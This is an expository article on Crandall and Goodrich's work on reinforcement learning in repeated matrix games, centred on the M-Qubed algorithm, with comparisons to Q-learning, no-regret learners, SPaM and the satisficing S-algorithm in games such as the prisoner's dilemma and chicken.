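# Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich on learning to compete, coordinate and cooperate in repeated games

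## Repeated games with an unknown partner

Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich are computer scientists who worked between 2003 and 2011 on how a self-interested learning program should behave when it plays the same game many times with little information about its partner. Crandall wrote his 2005 doctoral dissertation on the subject at Brigham Young University, with Goodrich as his adviser. Their main answer is M-Qubed, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the payoffs its own actions bring. They presented it in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (2005) and revised it in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (2011). They wanted it to be hard to exploit and still open to cooperation in any game, without advance information about what kind of game it was playing.

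### What the player can see

In a matrix game, each player picks an action without seeing the others' choices, and a table gives everyone's payoff for each combination of actions. In a repeated matrix game, the same players play many rounds, and Crandall and Goodrich assume that the players don't know how many. Each player wants the highest average payoff it can get. The authors call the other players associates, because they aren't necessarily opponents.

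After each round the player sees everyone's actions and its own payoff, but not its associates' payoffs. It does not know how they learn, or whether they learn at all. The 2011 paper also gives the player its own payoff table from the start, though the player could eventually fill in the table from what it observes. Crandall (2005), in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*, ranks what a learner might know, from least to most: its own actions and payoffs, its associates' actions, their payoffs, and their internal workings. M-Qubed observes the associates' actions but not their payoffs. A player that also knew the payoffs could work out which threats and offers would be likely to influence its associates.

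Crandall and Goodrich (2011) illustrate the difficulty with three quite different games in which the row player's payoffs are the same. In each game, the row player chooses a or b and the column player chooses c or d.

| Actions (row, column) | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff, competitive game | Column player's payoff, common-interest game | Column player's payoff, conflicting-interest game |
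|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, d | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| b, c | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| b, d | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Action a pays the row player 0.3 more than b whatever the column player does. It is the right choice in the competitive game, where the payoffs always add up to 1, and in the common-interest game, where the two players' payoffs are equal. In the conflicting-interest game, however, if both players choose the action that pays them more whatever the other does, they play a and c and get 0.3 and 0.4, when b and d would have given them 0.7 and 0.6. The row player cannot tell from its own payoffs which of these games it is in. It can judge only from the column player's behaviour, which may be a reaction to its own.

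### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

The conflicting-interest game above is a slightly lopsided prisoner's dilemma. In the symmetrical version that Crandall and Goodrich used in 2011, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

A pure strategy plays one action with certainty. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with set probabilities. For example, against an associate who always cooperates, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect averages 0.8, halfway between the 0.6 for cooperating and the 1 for defecting. The best response is the strategy that earns the most against what the others are currently doing. If the associate cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 0.6q on average, while defecting earns q + 0.2(1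 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q. Defecting therefore earns 0.2 + 0.2q more, which is positive for every q, so it is the best response to anything the associate might do.

Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is playing a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player a third of what they would have received if both had cooperated.

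The maximin value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

maximin value = max (over own strategies) of min (over associates' actions) of own expected payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability p does worst against an associate who always defects, averaging 0.2(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0, so the maximin value is 0.2, and the player secures it by always defecting. In other games, the maximin strategy can be mixed. In rock, paper, scissors (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), a clever opponent can hold any predictable player to 0. Choosing each throw with equal probability guarantees an average of 0.5, even against an opponent who knows the strategy, as long as the opponent cannot foresee individual throws. A player can compute its maximin value quickly with linear programming, using only its own payoff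 table.

The Nash bargaining solution (NBS) needs everyone's table. John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a fair and efficient division of the gains from agreement. Write m₁ and m₂ for the two players' maximin values. The NBS is then the feasible pair of average payoffs (v₁, v₂), with neither player below its maximin value, that maximises

(v₁ − m₁) × (v₂ − m₂)

A pair is feasible if the players can average it by mixing the outcomes in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma the two payoffs never total more than 1.2, so the gains over 0.2 never total more than 0.8, and a product of two numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are equal. The best product is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which mutual cooperation achieves at 0.6 each. Taking turns to exploit each other would average only 0.5 each, for a product of 0.09. (The formula printed in the 2011 paper subtracts the maximin values twice,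 once from the payoffs and again inside the product. Read literally it would score mutual defection level with mutual cooperation in this very game, so it is surely a slip.)

The learner never sees its associate's payoffs, so it cannot compute the NBS and play it. The experimenter, who has both payoff tables, uses the NBS as a benchmark.

### What repetition changes

Defection earns more in a single round because the other player has no later round in which to respond. In a repeated game, a player can base its next action on what the other player has done. A player using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. If each round leads to another with probability γ, steady cooperation against grim trigger earns 0.6/(1 − γ) in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, for an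 expected total of 1 + 0.2γ/(1 − γ). When γ is at least one half, cooperation earns at least as much as defection, so two grim-trigger players can cooperate in equilibrium.

The folk theorem generalises the point. If two players think that play will very probably continue, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each at least its maximin value is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs include 0.2 each, 0.6 each and infinitely many others, many of which are better for both players than the one-shot equilibrium. Crandall and Goodrich concluded in 2005 that a learner in a repeated game should not aim for the one-shot equilibrium.

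The theorem is much less help in choosing the right target. Crandall illustrates this with chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3.5. If neither swerves, they get 1 each. Always swerving is the fair compromise. But a driver who goes straight in every fifth round, against one who keeps swerving, averages 3.1 and leaves the other 2.8, both well above the 2 that either driver can guarantee itself. Whether this is worth trying depends on how the other driver will respond. Its payoffs and learning method would reveal that, but with an unknown partner, the driver doesn't know them.

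A player's action in a repeated game therefore both earns a payoff now and gives the associate something to learn from. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argue that learning among several agents is for this reason inseparable from teaching. In their example, the row player earns 1 from Up and 2 from Down if the column player plays Left, and 3 from Up and 4 from Down if the column player plays Right. Down is better in every round, but the column player does best to answer Down with Left and Up with Right. A row player who keeps playing Down therefore ends up with 2 a round, while one who keeps playing Up ends up with 3. A learner that always plays the best response to the associate's current play will never discover that Up leads to the higher payoff.

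### Q-learning with a partner who also learns

Much of the work on learning in games, M-Qubed included, starts from Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect from taking action a in situation, or state, s, with later rewards counting for less. A matrix game has no states of its own, but the actions of the previous round can stand in for them: "we both cooperated" is one state, "I defected and you cooperated" another. After each round the learner corrects the estimate for the action it has just tried:

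Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and V(s′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. With γ = 0.95, the value Crandall and Goodrich used for M-Qubed, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 0.6/0.05 = 12 and permanent mutual defection is worth 0.2/0.05 = 4.

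Suppose both players cooperated last time, and now the learner defects while its partner cooperates again. The learner's payoff is 1. If its estimate for defecting in that state was 10, its best estimate in the new state is 6, and α is 0.1, then the update target is 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward it, from 10 to 9.67. The learner now rates defecting lower than before, even though it just received the highest payoff in the game, because of the state that defecting led to. In principle, a Q-learner could learn this way that cooperating earns more in the long run.

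Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the true values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers α at a suitable pace, and if the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same chance of leading to each outcome. A partner who also learns makes the environment non-stationary. If the partner cooperates nine times out of ten after a round of mutual cooperation, then cooperating in that state earns 0.54 on average in the next round. Once the partner has learned to defect there, cooperating earns nothing. The old estimate may have been accurate for the partner's earlier behavior, but it is now wrong. Worse, the partner changes partly in response to the learner, so the learner's own experiments change the values it is trying to estimate.

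Q-learning may still work with other players, but the proof no longer covers that case. In practice, most learners of the early 2000s ended in mutual defection in self play, where copies of the same algorithm play each other. Crandall ran 50 trials of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a Q-learner that kept no record of earlier rounds, and 50 with WoLF-PHC, an algorithm by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso that gradually adjusts a mixed strategy. Neither algorithm could see its partner's actions, and both learned to defect in every trial. This is unsurprising for the memoryless Q-learner, which compares the recent payoffs of two actions. Defection has the higher payoff at any given moment, and the learner cannot detect that its own defections caused its partner to defect.

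No-regret learners, another popular family, also end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but for a different reason. In the long run, such an algorithm does at least as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the actions its partner took. Defecting would have earned 0.2 or 0.4 more in each round in which the learner cooperated, so a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds. This comparison is flawed because it holds the partner's past actions fixed, although a partner who faced constant defection would probably have stopped cooperating. When Crandall tested GIGA-WoLF, a no-regret algorithm by Bowling, against a copy of itself, it quickly settled on mutual defection and earned 1 per round, on a scale where mutual cooperation earned 3.

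Crandall recounts that in the 1990s Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites got Q-learners to cooperate some of the time by letting them remember earlier actions, though they still defected often. Predictability also seems to have mattered. In Crandall and Goodrich's 2005 experiments, a Q-learner that gradually stopped trying random actions did better in the prisoner's dilemma than one that kept trying them in a tenth of its rounds.

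The starting estimates matter too. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied two players who remember one round and act from a single shared table of estimates. They proved that such players can learn to abandon permanent defection if the initial estimates are optimistic enough. While both defect, the estimate for defecting falls towards the actual value of mutual defection. If the estimate for cooperating started above that value, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and the players try cooperating. With suitable starting values, they settle on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

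The proof also requires a condition on the payoffs that the prisoner's dilemma in the 2011 paper narrowly fails to meet. A player who defects once against Pavlov and then plays Pavlov too gains 0.4 immediately and loses 0.4 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. With any discounting, the later loss counts for less than the gain, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium of that game. If the temptation to defect were slightly smaller, Pavlov would be an equilibrium for a high enough discount factor.

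## What a good learner should achieve: security, coordination and cooperation

Crandall and Goodrich needed a standard for judging whether a learner played well. Researchers commonly used two, no regret and best response. Crandall and Goodrich reviewed both in 2011 and found neither sufficient for repeated games, although there are serious arguments for each.

### No regret

Regret is the gap between what a player earns and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same moves by the other players. No-regret learners eliminate this gap in the long run, which also makes them secure. The maximin strategy is a fixed strategy that averages at least the maximin value against any sequence of actions, so a learner that matches the best fixed strategy must reach that value too. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out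 that game theorists designed such rules for large populations. One player's choices hardly affect what a large population does next, so it makes sense to take the others' actions as given in that setting.

With a single partner, the same assumption can lead to absurd results. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the 2011 prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 60. Constant defection against those 100 cooperative moves would have earned 100, so the player's regret is 40. A player who defects for 100 rounds earns 1 in the first and 0.2 in each of the others, or 20.8 in total. No fixed strategy would have earned more against the moves tit-for-tat made in that match, so this player's regret is zero. Judged by regret, the defector played better than the cooperator, who earned almost three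 times as much. But the cooperator could never have earned 100, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, Pucci de Farias and Megiddo propose an algorithm that avoids this fault. It follows one candidate strategy for several rounds in a row, using a longer run each time it picks that candidate again, and rates the candidate only by the payoffs from those rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a long run of cooperation averages about 0.6 and a long run of defection about 0.2, so the algorithm comes to favour cooperation. They prove that it eventually does as well as the best candidate if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that the long-run payoff from following a candidate does not depend on what happened earlier. Grim trigger is not flexible, because after a single defection it defects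 in every later round.

By 2011, Crandall and Goodrich knew of no-regret algorithms that were less short-sighted. But they thought it was unclear how such algorithms could influence associates across many kinds of games without seeing the associates' payoffs.

### Best response and convergence

In 2002 Bowling and Veloso proposed two requirements for a learner. It should settle on a fixed strategy, and if the other players also settle on fixed strategies, its strategy should be a best response to theirs. No learner can meet both requirements against every opponent, so in practice they looked for convergence in self play.

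In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) adopted much the same goals and presented an algorithm that meets them with any number of players and actions. AWESOME computes a one-shot Nash equilibrium in advance, then compares how often each player used each action in successive blocks of rounds. It adapts to the others' strategies when they look fixed, but discards what it has learned and returns to the equilibrium when they seem to be changing. It needs to observe only the others' actions, but it must be given the whole game beforehand, including their payoffs.

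Crandall and Goodrich call these requirements minimal and make a good case for them. An opponent may be fixed because a programmer wrote its strategy by hand, because it is defective, or because it is content with a payoff well below the best available. A learner ought to cope with all of these. On the one-shot equilibrium, they note that the equilibria of the repeated game depend on how much players value the future. If players value it very little, only the one-shot equilibria remain. Repetition may also be mere practice, as when a team trains for a football match, and then it makes little sense to sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate in later practice rounds.

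Still, a program that always defects meets both requirements in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is the best response to any fixed strategy, and two programs that always defect are in equilibrium from the first round. They earn 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6. Powers and Shoham object that the requirements concern how an agent plays and not what it earns. In their version of chicken, two players who take turns daring and yielding never converge to a fixed strategy, yet they average 2.5 each, while two who always yield get 2.

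Crandall and Goodrich object to best response as a goal mainly because it does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In one of their common-interest games, both players get 1 if they play a and c, 0.5 if they play b and d, and nothing otherwise. Two players stuck on b and d are both playing best responses, because either would get nothing by switching alone. A repeated game may have infinitely many equilibria, so they want a learner to influence which one its associates settle on. They did not make any single equilibrium the universal goal, because a self-interested player can sometimes get its associates to accept one that suits it better.

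Powers and Shoham's criteria come closer to what Crandall and Goodrich wanted. Against a chosen class of opponents, the learner should earn nearly as much as a best response would. Against a copy of itself, it should earn at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for every player. Against anyone else, it should earn at least its maximin value. It must also reach these payoffs reasonably quickly.

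If the chosen class of opponents contains only fixed strategies, and one-shot equilibria set the standard for self play, then constant defection still passes in the prisoner's dilemma. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, therefore extended the class to opponents whose actions depend on the last few rounds. The larger class includes tit-for-tat, to which constant defection is a poor response. It also includes opponents that no learner can handle perfectly. Until someone defects, a learner can't tell grim trigger from a player who always cooperates. The best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect, but a learner that defects to find out which one it faces permanently loses grim trigger's cooperation.

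### The two goals of 2005

Crandall and Goodrich set two goals in their 2005 ICML paper. The first, the security property, is that a player should not learn strategies whose average payoff is below its maximin value. Always playing the maximin strategy satisfies this property but may mean giving up much higher payoffs, so they added a two-part compromise/cooperate property. The "influence" part applies when some sequence of actions would lead the other players to play in a way that lets the player earn more than its maximin value from then on. The player should find such a sequence and take advantage of the result. The "compromise" part requires the player to be open to influence itself in games that are not purely competitive. A learner that meets both requirements should therefore be able to cooperate with a copy of itself.

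Crandall and Goodrich admit that the influence part may be impractical "without omniscience". An example that Pucci de Farias and Megiddo use for another purpose shows why. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an opponent chooses at random for 20 rounds, then plays tails forever if the learner's first 20 choices matched a secret string. A learner that played the string can win every later round. The influence part therefore requires the learner to play it, although the opponent's behaviour gives no clue to the string and a random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Crandall and Goodrich asked only that a learner meet the standard with a large class of learning associates in a large class of games.

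In another respect the standard is low, since any payoff above maximin counts. Crandall and Goodrich clearly hoped for more. Shapley's game has three actions, and at most one player scores in each round. In the one-shot equilibrium, both players choose at random and average 1/3 each. If they take turns winning, they average 1/2 each. An average of 0.34 would satisfy the influence part as written, but it would miss nearly all of the possible gain.

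### The three goals of 2011 and the level of compromise

In 2011 the authors replaced this with a numerical target. They scale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and define its level of compromise as

level of compromise = (average payoff − maximin value + 1) / (NBS value − maximin value + 1)

The average is the player's long-run payoff per round. In the prisoner's dilemma the maximin value is 0.2 and the NBS value is 0.6, so the denominator is 1.4.

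| What happens in every round | Player's average payoff | Level of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates and the associate defects | 0.0 | 0.57 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| The player defects and the associate cooperates | 1.0 | 1.29 |

Each goal sets a minimum level of compromise. Security means never falling below the level that corresponds to the maximin value, here 0.71, in any game and with any associates. Coordination means reaching at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, in common-interest games, and cooperation means reaching the same level in conflicting-interest games.

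Security applies to all associates, but a claim that a learner coordinates or cooperates must specify a class of associates, which Crandall and Goodrich write as Ω. This restriction is unavoidable because no strategy can average more than 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma against a player who always defects, so no learner can score above 0.71. The smallest useful class contains only copies of the learner, and Crandall and Goodrich hoped to do well with a much wider one.

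The NBS target avoids the difficulty that grim trigger caused for Powers and Shoham. A player who always cooperates reaches level 1 with both grim trigger and the unconditional cooperator, without having to tell them apart. The player gives up the chance to exploit the unconditional cooperator, but the definition does not require exploitation.

The goals also conflict. Crandall and Goodrich observe in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* that security and efficiency often require completely different behaviour. A player has to risk a payoff of 0 to find out whether its partner will cooperate, and if it retreats too soon, it may give up on a partner that was about to learn to cooperate.

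### Weak points in the definitions

Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the formula keeps it usable in constant-sum games, where the NBS and maximin values are equal and the denominator would otherwise be zero. It also narrows the gap between the scores for getting the maximin value and getting the NBS value. If the NBS value is only 0.1 above maximin, a player who never cooperates and gets its maximin value scores 1/1.1, or 0.91, and would count as cooperative if ε were 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a score of 0.91 would mean an average payoff of about 0.47, roughly two-thirds of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A level of compromise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a player would score in the same game by getting only its maximin value, and averages over many games can hide failures to cooperate.

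Because the score uses the long-run average, finite losses don't affect it either. A learner could lose heavily for a million rounds and still count as secure if it played well from then on. Powers and Shoham address this by requiring reasonable speed, but the three goals of 2011 include no similar requirement.

A player can also score highly at its associate's expense. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested a strategy they call Bully, which always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff if the other player best-responds. In their game of chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Bully always goes straight. Against Q-learners it averaged about 3.37, more than the NBS value of 3. With the payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its level of compromise is 1.09.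 An associate that always swerves gets exactly its maximin value, so it meets the security goal even while Bully exploits it. Two Bullies always crash, which gives each a level of compromise of 0.5, below the secure level of 0.625.

This matters if people choose which learners to deploy. Someone who expects to meet Q-learners in this game would benefit from deploying Bully, but if enough people do so, Bully stops being a good choice. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and Riché therefore argue that doing well against a specified set of players is not enough. They propose aiming for a learning equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by deploying a different learning algorithm. Their example, learning tit-for-tat, learns the behaviour that maximises a measure of joint welfare and punishes a partner who appears not to be doing the same.

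Crandall and Goodrich's evolutionary tournaments partly answer this objection. Successful algorithms take a growing share of the population, so one that depends on exploiting weak associates suffers when they die out. But the population was limited to the 17 algorithms they had entered, so no designer could respond to the results by entering a new one. Clifton and Riché acknowledge a separate difficulty with learning equilibrium. There are usually many such equilibria, so designers need to agree in advance on a measure of welfare, and a player facing an unknown partner cannot count on such an agreement.

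### When the associate's payoffs are visible

Some of these problems become easier if a player can see its associate's payoffs and so compute the NBS. Crandall reports in his dissertation that the guarantees for his algorithms grow stronger as the players observe and use more information. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, describe "zero-determinant" strategies, which use knowledge of both payoff tables. With such a strategy, one player in a simple repeated game can impose a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, such as equality, whatever the other player does.

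Littman and Stone's Godfather is a simpler way of using such knowledge. It picks an outcome that gives both players more than their maximin values and plays its part as long as the other player does. If the other player deviates, Godfather holds that player to its maximin value until it resumes its part. In their prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, Godfather averaged 2.95 against a Q-learner that remembered its own last action. It averaged only 1.38 against a Q-learner without memory, which could not connect the punishment with its own earlier action.

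Manipulator, which Powers and Shoham introduced in their paper on bounded memory, opens with a version of Godfather's offer. Meanwhile, it experiments to see whether the other player's actions follow a pattern in the last few rounds. If they do, it plays a best response to that pattern. Otherwise, it keeps the offer open if the offer has produced high payoffs, and falls back on a simpler best-response rule if it hasn't. Whenever its average payoff drops too low, it plays its maximin strategy. Crandall and Goodrich compared 13 kinds of learner in 2011 and credited only Manipulator with security and both cooperation and compromise in self play.

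Crandall and Goodrich also noticed that copies of Manipulator would not need to know each other's payoffs in advance. Each copy could encode its payoff table in its actions during the opening rounds, then proceed as before. This would produce excellent results in self play, but an unrelated learner would not understand the code. With such learners, they expected the modified Manipulator to do little more than play a cautious best response, and to have trouble reaching compromises in some important games. Good results in self play may therefore be little guide to how well a learner plays with unrelated learners.

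*Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) presents SPaM (Social and Payoff Maximizing), an algorithm for games with visible payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich distinguish followers, which adapt to the associate's behaviour, from teachers, which try to change it. A follower can accept a good compromise but generally cannot propose one, and a teacher has the opposite limitation. Earlier algorithms such as Powers and Shoham's began by teaching and switched to following if teaching failed, whereas SPaM does both in every round.

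SPaM first computes a target solution, the sequence of joint actions that maximises the product of the players' gains over their maximin payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Crandall and Goodrich used, the target is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. Mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

SPaM then keeps a score of each player's "guilt", which starts at zero. If the associate defects while SPaM cooperates, the associate gets 5 instead of 3, and its guilt becomes 2 plus a small extra amount. SPaM estimates from experience what a guilty associate is likely to earn after each of SPaM's actions. It looks for an action that will push the associate's payoff below the target by the amount of the associate's guilt, or by the gap between target and maximin if that is smaller. Here the gap is smaller, so the required cut is 2. Cooperating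 would leave the associate with 3 or 5, so SPaM defects.

If the associate now cooperates, it gets 0, which is 3 below its target payoff, and this clears its guilt. Over the two rounds it has earned 5, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 6. If it defects again, its guilt shrinks but does not disappear, and the punishment continues. SPaM applies the same rules to itself, except that deviating from the target to punish a guilty associate adds no guilt. The aim is to make deviation unprofitable with as little punishment as possible, since long punishments lower payoffs and make it hard for a learner to tell which of its actions caused them.

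SPaM chooses an action using two sets of estimates. The teacher utility of an action is negative if the action would fail to encourage the associate to play its part in the target. The follower utility is SPaM's own expected payoff. In nine rounds out of ten, SPaM takes the action with the highest follower utility among those whose teacher utility is not negative, so when several punishments would work, it uses the one that leaves it with the highest expected payoff. In the remaining rounds, it mostly ignores the teacher utility and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and occasionally it acts at random.

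Crandall and Goodrich tested SPaM in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the tricky game. Each intended action had a 5% chance of turning into the opposite one, so players sometimes defected by accident. SPaM played against itself, WoLF-PHC and a variant of fictitious play, which responds to how often its partner has taken each action. With all three it averaged nearly the mutual-cooperation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, and it earned more than either of the other two algorithms did with the same partners. It also earned more than they did in the tricky game, but the margin was smaller than it might have been, because punishment there often had to last two rounds and its partners kept track of only one.

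The authors said that SPaM also seemed to do very well with people, but these results were preliminary and the paper gives no figures for them. They reported that it did less well than they wanted against fixed strategies, which cannot learn from punishment. SPaM also cannot learn to accept a fair solution that differs slightly from its own target. It works only if the player can see both payoff tables, because the target, guilt scores and size of the punishment all depend on what the associate earns.

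## How M-Qubed works: best response, caution and optimism

M-Qubed takes its optimism from an earlier and much simpler learner, the S-algorithm, which needs no information beyond its own actions and payoffs.

### The S-algorithm

The S-algorithm satisfices, in Herbert Simon's sense of searching until it finds an option that is good enough. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, developed it in 2003 from a method that Karandikar and colleagues had designed for games with two players and two actions. The player has an aspiration, which is the payoff it currently hopes for. If its last payoff was at least as high as its aspiration, it repeats its last action. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. After each round it updates the aspiration:

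aspiration ← λ × aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff

A high λ means slow learning. At λ = 0.99, the aspiration moves a hundredth of the way toward the latest payoff.

Suppose two such players start the 2011 prisoner's dilemma with λ = 0.99 and aspirations of 1. As long as both aspirations are above 0.6, a player is satisfied only when it defects and its partner cooperates. The satisfied player keeps defecting, but its partner chooses at random and soon defects too, which leaves both dissatisfied with 0.2. Such play averages 0.4 a round, so the aspirations fall, reaching 0.6 after about 110 rounds. Mutual cooperation is then the only outcome that satisfies both players. They typically reach it within about ten rounds and then repeat it forever, because their aspirations rise toward 0.6 without passing it.

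Mutual defection would satisfy a player only if the player's aspiration fell from 0.6 to 0.2. At λ = 0.99, that takes more than 100 rounds even if the player is exploited and gets nothing in every round, but at λ = 0.5 it takes only two such rounds.

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the S-algorithm in a larger social dilemma, in which each player divides units of a resource between itself and the group. Each player does best by keeping everything, although all would gain if all contributed. Two players using the algorithm usually cooperated fully or almost fully, but results worsened as the group grew. With ten players and a moderate number of options, the average reward fell toward 0.5, on a scale where full cooperation earns 1 and none earns 0.

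They also proved that against players who never contribute, the S-algorithm is almost certain to stop contributing too if λ is high enough. With eleven possible contributions, their lower bound on the probability of this is about 0.6 at λ = 0.99 and above 0.9999 at λ = 0.999, but learning takes about ten times as long at the higher λ.

In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (2004), Crandall and Goodrich extended the analysis to most games in which the players' interests are not fully opposed. An outcome is ε-Pareto efficient if no other outcome would raise every player's payoff by more than ε. Crandall and Goodrich proved that copies of the S-algorithm settle on such an outcome with a probability that approaches 1 as λ approaches 1, if the copies' aspirations start high enough.

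The proof relies on aspirations changing slowly. In one round, an aspiration can change by at most (1 − λ) times the range of payoffs, so the players spend at least a certain number of rounds in the band where only near-efficient outcomes satisfy everyone. In any round where such an outcome is possible, n players with m actions each have at least a 1 in mⁿ chance of reaching one. In a two-player, two-action game with payoffs from 0 to 1, λ = 0.994 gives a 99% chance of ending within 0.1 of efficiency, if an efficient outcome stays possible throughout.

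In some games, players whose aspirations fall can miss an outcome that is better for both. Suppose the row player always gets 3 from action A, but gets 4 or 1 from B, depending on what the column player does. Once the row player's aspiration has fallen to 3, playing A once is enough to make it play A forever. The column player then never gets more than 2, although another outcome would have given the row player 4 and the column player 3.

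Efficiency is also a weak standard. Exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma counts as efficient because no other outcome is better for the lone defector. Two S-algorithm players still don't settle on it, because the exploited player gets 0 and an aspiration that starts above 0 never falls all the way to 0.

The S-algorithm is not secure, however. In 2008 Crandall and Goodrich described a way to exploit it, which they called pumping. In their example, action B gives the player 3 or 2 and action A gives 4 or −9, depending on the opponent, so the player can guarantee 2 by always playing B. An opponent who can foresee the player's moves first lets the player get 3 from B until its aspiration is above 2. The opponent then cuts the payoff from B to 2. The dissatisfied player starts choosing at random and gets −9 whenever it picks A. Once its aspiration has fallen below 2, it settles on B again and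 the opponent can start over.

Slower learning limits the damage because the aspiration stays closer to the player's long-run average. But even WoLF-PHC, which doesn't plan ahead, learned to hold the S-algorithm below its guaranteed payoff of 2 in a similar game with three actions when λ was 0.99, though not when it was 0.999. Crandall and Goodrich proposed a secure variant called SALT, but it guarantees only what a player can secure with a single fixed action, since computing a mixed maximin strategy requires the payoff table.

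### States, estimates and the choice of action

M-Qubed has that table and also observes its associate's actions. The name stands for "Max or Minimax Q-learning". In each round, the player either takes the action with the highest estimate or plays its maximin strategy. Crandall and Goodrich usually ran the 2011 version with both players' actions in the previous round as the state. The prisoner's dilemma then has four states with two actions in each, so M-Qubed keeps eight estimates. It can use a longer history, but the number of states grows exponentially with the history's length, which slows learning.

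M-Qubed updates its estimates as a Q-learner does, except in how it values the next state. Instead of using the highest estimate there, it follows an algorithm called Sarsa and weights each estimate by the probability π(s′, a) that it will take that action:

V(s′) = sum over actions a of π(s′, a) × Q(s′, a)

If the estimates for the two actions in the next state are 12 and 4 and the player would choose each with equal probability, M-Qubed values the state at 8, while a Q-learner would value it at 12. The difference matters when a player uses a mixed strategy, because the player will often take actions other than the one with the highest estimate.

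To choose an action, M-Qubed compares its highest estimate in the current state with the value of getting the maximin payoff forever, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. If the highest estimate is above 4, M-Qubed takes the action with that estimate. Otherwise, it plays its maximin strategy, which here means defecting. It considers no other mixed strategies. Crandall and Goodrich wanted it to be unpredictable only when it needed protection. When cooperation was possible, they wanted it to be predictable, because random behaviour makes it harder for a partner to recognise an offer.

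### Optimism and action shadowing

This rule alone would often lead to cautious, unprofitable play, because good actions can look bad while the other player is still learning. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura use the term "action shadowing" for cases where one action appears better than another that could lead to a higher payoff. This happens because the learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions, while its payoff depends on everyone's actions.

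In the 2011 version of the stag hunt, for example, each player gets 1 if both take the risky action and 0.5 if both take the safe one. If they differ, the risk-taker gets 0 and the other player gets 0.75. Against a partner who chooses at random, the risky action averages 0.5 and the safe one 0.625, so a learner that compares these averages will turn to the safe action. If its partner does the same, the risky action becomes even less attractive, and neither player finds out that they could both be getting 1. The risky action is better only if the partner takes it more than two-thirds of the time.

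M-Qubed counters this by starting every estimate at the highest possible value. With payoffs of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 1/0.05 = 20. When both players take the risky action, the update target is 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, so the estimate doesn't fall. When both play safe, the target is 19.5, so the estimate for playing safe drops. Taking the risk alone lowers the estimate for the risky action twice as fast, so the players may still settle on the safe action. But the estimates fall slowly, which gives the players many chances to take the risk together before that happens.

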